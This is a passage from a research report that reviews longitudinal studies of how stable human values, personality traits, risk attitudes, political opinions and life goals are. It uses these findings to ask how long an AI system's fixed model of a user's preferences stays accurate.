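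Another problem is that the Dutch translation asked about "the family", while the original questionnaire asked about "family security". This was one of three items Leijen and colleagues used to measure security, the value that rose most among Millennials. They were about 21 at the start and 33 at the end, so part of the rise might have come from caring more about their families, with little change in how they felt about safety or order.

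The German population survey has a similar weakness. It measured conservation with questions about how important it was to have children and a happy relationship, and openness with questions about travel and fulfilling one's potential. Starting a family could change these answers without changing how someone felt about tradition. But conservation also rose in the activists' survey, which measured it with questions about social order, politeness and respect for tradition.

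The German studies also used people's raw ratings, whereas the main Dutch analyses subtracted each person's average rating. If all of someone's ratings rose by the same amount, the German method would show a change in every value and the Dutch method would show none.

The hardest problem is separating the effects of age from those of generation. A 60-year-old and a 30-year-old surveyed in 2008 differed in age, but also in when they were born (1948 and 1978). No calculation can fully separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year, because any two of them determine the third. Leijen and colleagues grouped people into four generations and attributed most of the differences between old and young to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu used ten narrower birth groups and attributed most of the differences to age.

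*Human Values Across the Lifespan*, which compared people of different ages, found that hedonism was steadily lower at older ages from 18 to 75. In the Dutch panel, younger generations also cared more about pleasure than older ones, but people did not care less about it as they aged. If an AI adjusted a Dutch user's target each year to match the age difference, it would gradually give pleasure less weight in their plans without good reason.

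Short studies are especially hard to interpret. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found that their value priorities were highly stable, except that women's conservation values became less stable after 50. Later researchers disagree about the direction of the small average changes. Leijen and colleagues say self-transcendence and conservation rose in this sample, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu say both fell.

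*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer, 2019) reviewed 19 publications covering 25 groups of adults and also found no consistent pattern. Rank-order stability was moderate to high. Average changes were small and rarely matched what theory predicted or the differences between older and younger people.

Both papers that argue for lifelong change also rely on weaker evidence. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that about half of the variation in people's scores was within the same person over time, and took this as a sign of how much individuals change. Smallenbroek and colleagues made the same argument about Germany. But random error also makes a person's scores vary between surveys. If the Dutch questionnaire's reliability is about 0.55, noise alone could account for 45% of the variation. Steady individual trends explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in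 the Dutch study. Real change could account for more than that, because people's values can also move irregularly, but it must account for far less than half.

### How far the average moves

The average changes below are on a common scale. For the German panels, each figure is the total change divided by the spread of scores in the first survey and by the number of decades.

| Study | Ages covered | Average change per decade, in standard deviations |
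|---|---|---|
| Smallenbroek and Stanciu, Netherlands | 25 to 70 | universalism +0.21, hedonism +0.08, stimulation −0.15, achievement −0.15 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, German population | about 21 to 45 | conservation +0.22 to +0.24, self-transcendence +0.12, openness −0.28, self-enhancement −0.18 to −0.28 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, German activists | about 28 to 46 | conservation +0.21, self-transcendence +0.11, openness 0, self-enhancement −0.08 |
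| Thalmayer and colleagues, United States | 18 to 63 at the start | putting self-interest first −0.19 |

A change of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile of the original scores. A change that small is hard to notice over ten years. At the American rate, the average person's self-interest score would take about 52 years to fall by one standard deviation.

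These shifts can add up, though. Over 26 years, openness in the German population fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, and a target fixed at age 21 would have missed the whole decline. Rank-order stability doesn't measure shifts that a whole population shares, so the Dutch panel's figure of 0.80, corrected for measurement error, leaves out part of the drift.

The Dutch data suggest that updating an AI's target according to the average trend for the user's age would do very little to correct for this. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's model included age, gender, birth group, time in the panel and the state of the economy, and together these explained less than 6% of the variation in any value. Some people changed twice as fast as average and others did not change at all.

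Even the direction of change can vary between groups. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 Italians in their twenties three times at four-year intervals. Power became more important to the Italians but less important to the Dutch Millennials. Achievement became less important to the Italians, while its importance held steady among the Dutch.

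The Italians' scores were also much more stable than their age would suggest. The average correlation was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, compared with 0.54 over a single year for Dutch adults of all ages. Italians in their twenties are unlikely to have changed less in four years than the Dutch did in one, so a better questionnaire probably explains much of the gap. The Italian study used one that Schwartz had designed for his own theory. It asks people how similar they are to someone in a short description. The increase from 0.69 to 0.77 fits the evidence that values settle during the twenties.

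### Which priorities last

A fixed target depends most on a person's strongest values, so it matters whether those are more stable than the rest. Lake and colleagues tested this on 2,875 Australians, using a finer version of Schwartz's theory with 20 values. People repeatedly chose the most and least important values from sets of five instead of rating each one. Over two years, the average correlation was 0.55 for values and 0.75 for personality traits.

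The researchers then estimated how the correlation varied with how important a value was to people. For power over resources, which includes wealth, it was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. Averaged over all 20 values, the correlation at the 80th percentile was 0.77, about the same as for traits. The exceptions were benevolence and security, which were no more stable among people who valued them highly. Lake and colleagues suggest that social pressure leads people to act on these two values however much they care about them.

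If this pattern holds over longer periods, averages like those from the Dutch panel make fixed targets look less accurate than they are. An assistant that knew a user's strongest values could stay right about them for years, even as its record of the weaker ones became unreliable. But two years is a short test, and some of the difference could be noise, since people may answer more carefully about what matters to them. Lake and colleagues doubt that noise explains the pattern, because they would expect the most noise in the middle of the scale, but stability usually rose steadily from the bottom to the top.

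When values change, they tend to follow Schwartz's circle. *The Structure of Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports four studies in which compatible values usually rose or fell together, while conflicting ones moved in opposite directions. Vecchione and colleagues found the same among young Italians. So if an assistant learns that its user now cares more about security, it has some reason to check whether they still want as much excitement. It should not assume that they want less, because the circle describes groups better than individuals. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite research across European countries in which more than 30% of people had values that did not fit the circle.

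## How stable are personality traits and attitudes to risk?

Personality traits are only indirect evidence about how long a fixed target stays accurate, because they describe how a person tends to behave, not what they want an AI to bring about. But psychologists have measured traits in more people and over longer periods than anything else this report covers, so trait studies are the best evidence of how change builds up over a lifetime.

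Most of this research uses the Big Five traits, which are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers often reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability.

### When personality settles

The best-known older estimates come from *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000), which collected 3,217 correlations from 152 long-running studies. Over about seven years, the average correlation between people's earlier and later trait scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. On these figures, a target set at 55 should stay noticeably more accurate than one set at 30.

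Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, repeated the analysis with studies published since 2005, using 189 samples and 178,503 people to estimate rank-order stability. Stability again rose through childhood and adolescence, but they found little sign of a further rise after about age 25. If they are right, a target set at age 30 should stay accurate about as long as one set at 50.

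Personality traits may become less stable in old age. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, compared people of different ages over four, eight and 12 years, using 15,465 Australians and 21,777 Germans. In Australia, stability clearly declined after age 50. The German results were more mixed but generally showed the same pattern. Changes in health accounted for the decline, so a study that loses its sickest members could miss it. For an AI that serves an older person, a serious illness may be a better reason to check the target than age alone.

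Bleidorn and colleagues also found that narrow traits were less stable than broad ones. Extraversion, for example, includes assertiveness and enjoyment of company, and a person's position on either is less likely to last than their position on extraversion as a whole. A detailed description of someone's personality should therefore go out of date sooner than a general one.

### How much of a person's position lasts

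The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey of German households, included the same 15 questions about personality in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. Schimmack (2019) used these four surveys to separate the stable part of each trait from the part that changes. He removed measurement error by comparing people's answers to different questions within each survey.

The first two columns of figures below are his estimates of c and s. The last two are calculated with the formula c + (1 − c) × sᵗ.

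| Trait | Stable component | Annual stability of the changing part | Error-free correlation after 4 years | Error-free correlation after 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Openness | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Agreeableness | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On average, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.78 in the first four years, but only to 0.70 over the next eight. If this model is right, a record of someone's traits loses accuracy mostly in its first few years.

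The stable component averages 69% in the German panel, lower than the 83% that Anusic and Schimmack had estimated by pooling many smaller studies. Changes in personality also last longer in the panel. By Schimmack's account, 65 to 79% of a change was still there a year later, compared with only about 30% in the pooled studies. He had to infer the panel's annual figures because its surveys were four years apart.

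These correlations are lower than the 0.80 estimated for the values of Dutch adults over 12 years, but this doesn't mean values are more stable than traits. The Dutch calculation treats any change that fades within weeks as noise, whereas Schimmack's method treats it as real if it affects a person's answers to several questions at once.

A habit of describing oneself in flattering terms can be mistaken for a lasting trait, as can the habit of agreeing with survey statements. Schimmack estimated this self-flattery separately and found a stable component of 0.64, the same as for conscientiousness.

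The main weakness of the German study is that 12 years is too short to tell whether the stable component really lasts.

### Following people for 50 years or more

The study by Damian and colleagues followed American high school students who described their own personalities in 1960, when they were about 16. Fifty years later, 1,795 of them answered a shorter version of the same questionnaire. It covered ten traits, including calmness, tidiness and leadership.

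The average rank-order stability was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. The corrected figures ranged from 0.13 for impulsiveness to 0.43 for mature personality, a scale close to conscientiousness. The correction is uncertain because it relies on a separate group of only 38 people who took the questionnaire twice in two weeks.

A correlation of 0.31 is far below the German stable component of 0.69. One possible explanation is that the Americans were only 16 at the start, and their rank order may have changed a lot before 25 and much less afterwards. Another is that there is no stable component. In that case, Conley's annual stability of 0.98 implies a correlation of 0.36 after 50 years, which is close to 0.31. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because it began in adolescence and has no surveys between the first and the last.

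Studies that began with adults would be a better test, but the few available have mixed results. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) describes two of them. Among 99 men who took a personality test in middle age and again 30 years later, correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 across the test's 13 scales. Among Harvard graduates surveyed at about 22 and 67, the correlations were 0.20 for neuroticism, 0.19 for extraversion and 0.38 for openness.

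None of these figures is corrected for measurement error. Still, if 69% of the differences between people never faded, a measure with a reliability of 0.75 should give a correlation of at least 0.52. The Harvard figures are well below that, which suggests that some of the "stable" component fades over four or five decades. They could also be low because the graduates were not quite 25 at the start, or because the two surveys measured the traits differently.

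In the American study, the average score on a trait moved by 0.63 standard deviations over 50 years. Calmness rose by 1.07 and sensitivity to other people's feelings by 1.12, while vigour did not change. The true shifts may be smaller, because the 1960 records do not distinguish a skipped question from a score of zero, which could have made the teenagers' scores too low. When Damian and colleagues compared people in their twenties with people in their sixties in another sample, the differences were mostly in the same direction but averaged only about 0.25 standard deviations.

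To count how many individuals had changed, the researchers divided each person's change by the amount of error to expect in the difference between two scores:

reliable change index = (later score − earlier score) / √(2 × SE²)

SE is the standard error of a single score, which equals the standard deviation times √(1 − R), where R is the reliability. This version assumes both questionnaires are equally reliable, but the study used a separate error for each. A person counts as changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

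On an average trait, 40% of people had changed, with 21% changing on leadership and 61% on mature personality. Nearly everyone (97.9%) had changed on at least one of the ten traits, and 58.9% on four or more. If nobody had really changed and the errors on the ten traits were independent, only about 40% of people would have crossed the threshold for change on at least one trait.

Some of the other 60% on each trait may also have changed, because the test for change is strict. With a reliability of 0.8, which is typical of these scales, a person's score has to move by 1.24 standard deviations to count as changed, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to the 89th percentile. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, the students' average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations between the ages of about 21 and 26, but only 14.3% of them counted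 as having reliably increased.

To measure profile stability, Damian and colleagues compared each person's ordering of the ten traits at 16 with their ordering at 66. The average correlation was 0.37. But when they paired each teenager's profile with the later profile of a random person, the correlation was 0.25, because most people's profiles are somewhat alike. After they subtracted the group's average score on each trait, the correlation was 0.17 for the real pairs and 0.01 for the random ones. So a little of what made a 16-year-old's profile unusual remained at 66, but not enough to be much use to an assistant.

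Adults' personality profiles change much less over shorter periods. Damian and colleagues cite a study of 805 pairs of twins aged 34 to 46, in which the average correlation between a person's profiles five years apart was 0.86. It was 0.76 after subtracting what people's profiles had in common.

### The Scottish study

Harris and colleagues covered an even longer period, 63 years, and found almost no stability. In 1950, teachers rated 1,208 Scottish children, aged about 14, on self-confidence, perseverance, stability of moods, conscientiousness, originality and desire to excel. At about 77, 174 of them rated themselves on the same six characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The highest correlation between the teachers' ratings and the later ones was 0.12, and none was significantly above zero.

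This is weaker evidence of change than it looks. At 77, people's own ratings correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with those of the friend or relative, although both were describing the same person at the same time. The comparison with the teachers' ratings also involved different raters, and used a single question for each characteristic, so the correlations would have been low even if nobody had changed. With so few people, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.15 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a weak but real connection.

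The teachers also tended to give better ratings to children with higher intelligence scores. Harris and colleagues tried to remove such effects with a more complex model that combined the two sets of later ratings. It gave a stability of 0.26 for moods, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.50, and 0.22 for conscientiousness. Only the result for moods was statistically significant. Harris and colleagues concluded that personality in old age may be quite different from personality in childhood.

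That conclusion is reasonable, and it agrees with the American study. But neither study provides much evidence about a target set when a person is 35. At most, they show that an AI should not rely on a description of a teenager to predict what that person will be like in old age.

### Average trends and individual departures

People's traits also change on average as they age. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006), which pooled 92 samples, suggested that these changes were large. People became more conscientious, emotionally stable and socially dominant, especially between the ages of 20 and 40. According to Damian and colleagues, the estimated change was a quarter to a third of a standard deviation per decade. For conscientiousness and emotional stability, that would add up to about one standard deviation between 20 and 70, but this total was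 an extrapolation because most of the studies lasted less than ten years.

Across 276 samples and 242,542 people, Bleidorn and colleagues found slightly smaller total changes in traits overall than earlier estimates, but emotional stability increased steadily throughout life and by more than those estimates. If an assistant learned to offer a 20-year-old user frequent reassurance, it might be offering too much by the time the user was 50.

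*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) has the newest estimates. It combined eight panels from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, covering 166,971 people, and estimated how the average person changes from age 15 to 90. Extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. These changes were about as large as those in life satisfaction, which fell by 0.51, and self-esteem, which rose by 0.22, although both are supposedly more changeable than personality. People's ratings of their own health changed far more, falling by 1.48.

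They also added up every yearly rise and fall, regardless of direction. By this measure, the traits moved about 0.02 standard deviations a year, and conscientiousness moved 1.91 over the 75 years, four times its net change. Some of the extra movement is real, since a trait can rise in youth and fall in old age. Some is probably noise, because random errors in the estimate for each age add to this total but mostly cancel out in the net change. The importance of religion, the item closest to a basic value, had the smallest total of all 32 measures, at 0.97.

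Schimmack found hardly any average change in the German panel between 2005 and 2017. Neuroticism fell by 0.13 standard deviations by 2009 and then stayed about the same, which looks more like an effect of taking the survey again than of getting older. Conscientiousness was 0.26 lower in 2017, although the meta-analyses predict a rise in younger adults. But he combined adults of all ages, so rises among the young and falls among the old could have offset each other.

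Whatever the size of the average trend, most people do not follow it closely. If r is the error-free correlation between two dates, and people's scores are equally spread out at both, individual changes have this standard deviation around the average change:

√(2 × (1 − r))

With the German average correlation of 0.70 over 12 years, individual changes have a spread of 0.77 standard deviations. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a third of people end up at least that far above or below where the average trend would put them. At 0.02 standard deviations a year, the trend would move people by only about 0.24 over the same period. Adjusting a target for the user's age would therefore help as little with traits as with values.

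*Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, a meta-analysis of 229 studies with 230,492 participants, confirms that at every age, people differ in how their traits change. These differences were largest in childhood and shrank in young adulthood. Among traits, they were largest for neuroticism and smallest for openness and agreeableness.

They were also larger over longer intervals. The researchers took this as evidence against the idea that each person has a set point to which their personality keeps returning. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because even with a fixed set point, people's changes would spread out for the first few years before levelling off. It would be stronger evidence if they were still spreading out after 20 or 30 years.

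### Attitudes to risk

A person's attitude to risk is closer to something an AI would act on than a personality trait is. Bagaïni and colleagues examined 358 measures of risk preference, using data on 579,114 respondents from 33 long-running survey programmes. They sorted the measures into stated attitudes, reported behaviour and choice tasks, which include lotteries and games with uncertain rewards.

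| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported behaviour | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choice task | Share of risky options chosen in a set of lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

After separating noise from real change, Bagaïni and colleagues found similar patterns of change for all three kinds of measure. Stated attitudes and reported behaviour were somewhat less stable than the major personality traits. Stated attitudes were most stable in middle age. Choice tasks supplied only about 2% of the correlations over time, usually across shorter intervals, so the evidence on them is much more limited.

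The averages also conceal large differences between subjects. For reported behaviour, reliability was 0.91 for smoking but 0.18 for ethical risks.

### When methods disagree

The average correlation between different kinds of risk measures was about 0.1 or less, so someone who says they enjoy taking risks is only slightly more likely than average to choose a risky lottery.

Measurement noise cannot fully explain these low correlations. If two methods measured the same thing and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between them would be the square root of the product of their reliabilities. That would be √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39 for stated attitudes and choice tasks, and √(0.61 × 0.60) = 0.60 for stated attitudes and reported behaviour. The observed correlations are far below both. Bagaïni and colleagues also found, across 65,432 correlations between pairs of measures, that differences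 in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation. Whether the two measures were of the same kind explained 7.5%, and whether they concerned the same area of life explained 11.2%.

The methods may therefore measure different things. What people do depends on opportunity as well as attitude, since someone without a car cannot drive recklessly, and it can also reflect addiction. Results from choice tasks depend partly on how well a person handles numbers, and the tasks' strict rules may leave little room for the person's usual tendencies. To answer a general question about risk, people have to sum up many situations, and they may think of different ones each time.

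Measurement error could make an AI's original target look out of date even when the person's preferences haven't changed. Suppose an investment assistant that learns from behaviour gives its users a choice task, labels the half who take more risk "bold" and the other half "cautious", and repeats the task six months later. With a reliability of 0.25, about 42% of users will switch labels even if nobody's attitude has changed, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. With a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.61, about 29% will switch.

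Averaging the results of five equally reliable tasks would raise the reliability from 0.25 to 0.63, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, if their errors were independent. Five tasks done in one sitting would probably raise it less, because the same mood or misunderstanding could affect them all.

But more data from one method would not resolve the disagreement between methods. If the assistant set its target with a questionnaire and checked it against a choice task the same afternoon, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.1, about 47% of users would get a different label from the second measure. Adding more choices to the task would make its labels more consistent, but no closer to what the questionnaire measured.

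The most consistent record of a person's attitude to risk may not be the best one for an assistant to act on. Smoking is among the easiest risks to measure reliably, but if a smoker wants to quit, an assistant shouldn't infer from their smoking that they don't mind the danger. Stated attitudes have the opposite problem, since people may say they would take more risks with money than they do when they could lose it. An assistant needs to know whether its target records behavior or stated attitudes, and to use the same method again before it concludes that the person has changed.

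## How fast do political opinions, life goals and career interests change?

Political opinions, life goals and career interests are more specific than basic values, so an AI can act on them more directly. An assistant might plan a person's savings around their goals or suggest jobs that match their interests. Researchers have the most evidence about opinions, but sociologists disagree about how much of the change in people's survey answers lasts.

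### Updating or fluctuating

Suppose Maya rates her support for higher health spending from 1 to 5 in three surveys, each two years apart. She answers 2 in the first survey and 4 in the second. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compare two models that predict different third answers.

In the active updating model, each answer starts from the last one:

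answerₜ = answerₜ₋₁ + changeₜ

Something changed Maya's answer from 2 to 4, and it will stay near 4 until something else changes it. Once we know her second answer, her first doesn't help us predict later ones.

In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed position and each answer departs from it temporarily:

answerₜ = settled position + fluctuationₜ

Her settled position could be 2, 3 or 4, and her two answers are equally good evidence of it, so the best prediction is their average.

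| Model | First answer | Second answer | Predicted third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active updating | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Settled dispositions | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Kiley and Vaisey combine the two models in one formula:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

φ is the weight on the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if everyone is fluctuating around a settled view, and it moves towards 1 if people are updating. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third one overall, and α allows for a shift in the average. With α = 0, β = 1 and φ = 0.62, the prediction for Maya would be 3.24.

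Maya's own third answer cannot show which model is right, since a 4 could come from either. The test needs answers from many people.

The difference matters for an AI that recorded Maya's first answer as its target. If she has updated, the target is out of date and the AI should replace the 2 with a 4. If she has a settled view, the target is not out of date, but it may have been inaccurate from the start because she happened to answer low that day. Replacing it with her latest answer could make it better or worse, so averaging her answers would be safer. An AI that always adopts the newest answer will keep up with people who update, but for everyone else it will mostly follow random variation in their answers.

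### Which opinions change for good?

Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of Americans three times each between 2006 and 2014. The questions covered politics, religion, family and social habits. On 75 of the questions (41%), they found no evidence that people updated their views. For those questions, an answer from four years earlier predicted a person's current answer as well as one from two years earlier.

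The other 108 questions (59%) showed some updating, but usually not much. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three surveys, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all 257 were only fluctuating between answers, about half of them (129) would have repeated their second answer in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

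That estimate is probably too low, because some people who really changed their minds would be among the 129. Suppose x people changed for good and all kept their new answer, while half of the other switchers kept theirs by chance:

x + (257 − x) / 2 = 147

This gives an estimate of 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample, who changed for good, with a margin of error from about 6 to 68 people. Only about one in seven of those who switched had changed for good. If 1.6% of people changed every two years and none changed back, an AI target fixed at the start would be wrong about this question for roughly 8% of people after ten years.

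By Kiley and Vaisey's method, the share of people who showed lasting change was below 1% on most questions and never above 5%. Even if those figures were doubled, lasting change would be uncommon over two years.

The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions on gay marriage. Changes in people's habits and affiliations, such as going to church, meeting friends in a bar or supporting a party, also lasted longer than changes in most private attitudes. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that other people help sustain these changes. For example, someone who joins a church makes friends there, which gives them a reason to keep going.

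Other answers changed because their subject had changed. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ. When Kiley and Vaisey analysed the three groups separately, φ was 0.95 for the group interviewed from 2008 to 2012, who had a new president by their second interview, but only 0.57 for the group interviewed entirely under Barack Obama. Someone who trusted one president and distrusts the next may still want the same things. Answers about whether the government spends too much or too little can likewise change because the budget did. An AI's target would stay accurate for longer if it recorded the policies a person wants instead of their opinion of the current government.

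Age made a consistent difference on only 22 questions. On most of these, people aged 30 or under updated more. There was no evidence of updating after 30 on trust in other people or on whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. But older people updated more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Perhaps people don't think much about this until their own parents are old.

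The method can miss some kinds of change. Noise pushes φ towards 0.5, so a badly worded question can make people look settled. People who change their minds between every pair of surveys also look as if they are fluctuating. If everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, the shift shows up in α and not in φ.

This last problem affects how to read the results on marijuana. Support for legalisation rose from about 35% of American adults in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on this question and attributed the rise mainly to younger generations replacing older ones. But support also rose among the people who were interviewed repeatedly, as Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025) point out in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*. Some of these people must have changed their minds, and a target fixed in 2006 would have missed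 that change.

### How much, instead of whether

Researchers have since counted settled questions in other ways, with very different results. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same 183 questions using a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. They analysed each group of respondents separately, running 536 tests in total. Only three questions showed updating in all three groups: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars and had a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

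In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch argued that four-year surveys are too short to show how people change. He used six longer-running panels from five countries and modeled each person's change as their own straight-line trend plus yearly fluctuations.

| Study | Years covered | Number of tests | Lasting change | Settled | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiley and Vaisey | 4 | 183 | 59% | 41% | – |
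| Vaisey and Kiley | 4 | 536 | 16% | 71% | 13% |
| Lersch | 3 to 36 | 428 | 69% | 26% | 4% |

These percentages are a poor guide to how quickly a target becomes inaccurate. A question counts as showing lasting change if there is enough evidence that anyone changed, so the percentage will be higher in larger samples and longer studies. This helps explain why it fell from 59% to 16% when Vaisey and Kiley stopped pooling the three groups.

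Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues make this criticism in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* and propose measuring the amount of change instead. They note that the people in Lersch's study changed by only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years on average, so the two sides' results differ less than their conclusions do. At that rate, the average person would take more than a century to change by one standard deviation.

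Edelmann and colleagues fitted Lersch's model to 609 questions from seven panels. They set aside short-term fluctuation and noise, then divided the remaining variation into lasting differences between people (D) and change within people during the study (C). Their measure is:

ω = C / (C + D)

The median ω was 9.4%, half of all questions had values between 5.3% and 13.9%, and the highest was 26%. Change mattered most for questions about particular leaders, personal finances and satisfaction with life, and least for questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties.

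A share of 9% sounds negligible, but it understates how far people move between the start and end of a study. Edelmann and colleagues compare each person with their own position at the midpoint, when by definition they have not moved at all, and average over every survey. In a study with three evenly spaced surveys, the variation due to change is 1.5 × C at the first and last surveys and zero at the middle one. If people's trends are unrelated to where they stand at the midpoint, the error-free correlation between the first and last surveys is:

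(D − 1.5 × C) / (D + 1.5 × C)

In the General Social Survey, the median ω, the share of differences between people that change explains, was 6.9%. With C = 0.069 and D = 0.931, the correlation over four years is about 0.80. The true figure is probably higher, because with so few answers per person the model will fit some noise as a trend. Still, opinions may drift noticeably within four years even when ω is below 10%.

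Change also explained more of the variation among people without a college degree than among graduates on over 80% of the General Social Survey questions. The gap was usually less than two percentage points, but for political ideology the share was almost four times as large among non-graduates. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college makes people's views more stable, though graduates differ from other people in many ways besides education. An assistant might need to check a non-graduate's political outlook somewhat more often than a graduate's.

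Some contested opinions change little. Kustov and colleagues (2021) examined attitudes to immigration in nine panels, using several methods to account for measurement error, and found that these attitudes stayed very stable even through major economic and political shocks.

A political opinion may last without resting on someone's deeper values. *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?* (Dias, 2025) examined two panels with more than 22,000 respondents and found no compelling evidence that stable policy opinions were substantially more principled. Party loyalty could also keep an opinion steady. So even if a user gives the same answer for years, an assistant shouldn't treat that answer as one of their basic values and apply it to new questions.

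### Can an assistant tell who has changed?

A low average rate of change could mean that most people's views moved slightly, which would leave nearly everyone's target roughly right. It could also mean that a few people reversed their views while the rest stayed the same, in which case a few targets would be badly wrong and the others still accurate.

Keskintürk and colleagues tried to tell these possibilities apart for marijuana legalisation. They ran a million simulations that varied how many people changed their views, how far and in which direction, and how reliable their answers were. They then kept the 911 that best matched the real survey. Most of the change in these was towards support, but the survey could not show whether many people had made small changes or a small number had made large ones, because the 911 included simulations of both kinds.

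Identifying the individuals who had changed was even harder. The researchers simulated populations in which they knew who had really changed, then tried to pick those people out from their survey answers. They identified 43% of them in a simulation based on the marijuana question and 36% in one based on abortion. The figure was 61% for a question about immigration spending, with 17 surveys over 34 weeks.

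An assistant that asked its user a yes-or-no question every two years would have the same difficulty. It could ask more often and in more detail. It could also ask directly whether the person had changed their mind, which none of these surveys did in the analyses above. Without such follow-up, a single changed answer is a weak reason to rewrite the assistant's target.

### Life goals from 18 to 40

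Atherton and colleagues (2020) studied students who entered the University of California, Berkeley, in 1992. The students rated the importance of more than 20 life goals, such as having children or becoming wealthy, several times during college, and 251 of the original 508 rated them again at about age 40. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error, but the average changes, given in standard deviations, are not.

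| Goal | Correlation, age 18 to 22 | Correlation, age 22 to 40 | Correlation, age 18 to 40 | Average change, age 18 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.63 | −0.19 |
| Family and relationships | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Aesthetic (being creative) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −0.38 |
| Political (having influence) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.40 |
| Social (helping others) | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.08 |
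| Hedonistic (having fun) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| Economic (career and wealth) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

People's life goals, relative to those of their peers, changed almost as much during four years of college as during the next 18 years. An AI target set in the first week of college would have had an average correlation of 0.63 with students' goals at graduation. A target set at graduation would have had a correlation of 0.55 with their goals at age 40. For family goals, the correlation was higher over the 18 years after graduation than over the four years of college.

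Economic goals were the least stable over the whole period. How much a user wanted wealth at 18 would therefore be a fairly poor guide for an AI managing their money or planning their career when they were 40.

Every goal became less important on average, but a fixed target may lose less accuracy than this suggests. When all of someone's goals become less important together, their priorities stay the same. Atherton and colleagues also suggest that people drop some goals because they have achieved them. Someone who wanted to get married at 22 and has now been happily married for ten years may rate marriage as a less important goal but still want to be married. An assistant would be wrong to infer from the lower rating that they care less about their marriage.

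As with personality traits, the average change was small compared with the differences between individuals. From age 22 to 40, the average importance of goals fell by 0.13 standard deviations. But a correlation of 0.55 between the two ages implies that individual changes had a spread of about 0.95 standard deviations, so goals must have become more important to many people.

Changes in personality gave only limited clues to changes in goals. People who became more extraverted tended to care more about having fun (a correlation of 0.70 between the two trends), and those who became more conscientious tended to care more about family (0.53). But only ten of the 35 pairs of traits and goals had clearly related trends, so an assistant that noticed its user had become more organised might still not know what they now wanted to achieve.

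The participants were students at a selective university, and their median salary by age 40 was $97,000, so the results might not hold for people with less secure lives. The half who left the study had rated political and family goals slightly higher at the start. The study didn't survey participants between ages 22 and 40, so it can't show when the later changes happened.

### Career interests

Psychologists usually sort career interests into six types: realistic (hands-on work), investigative (science and research), artistic, social (helping and teaching), enterprising (leading and selling) and conventional (organising information). The types describe the kind of work a person enjoys, which can stay the same while their ambition rises or falls.

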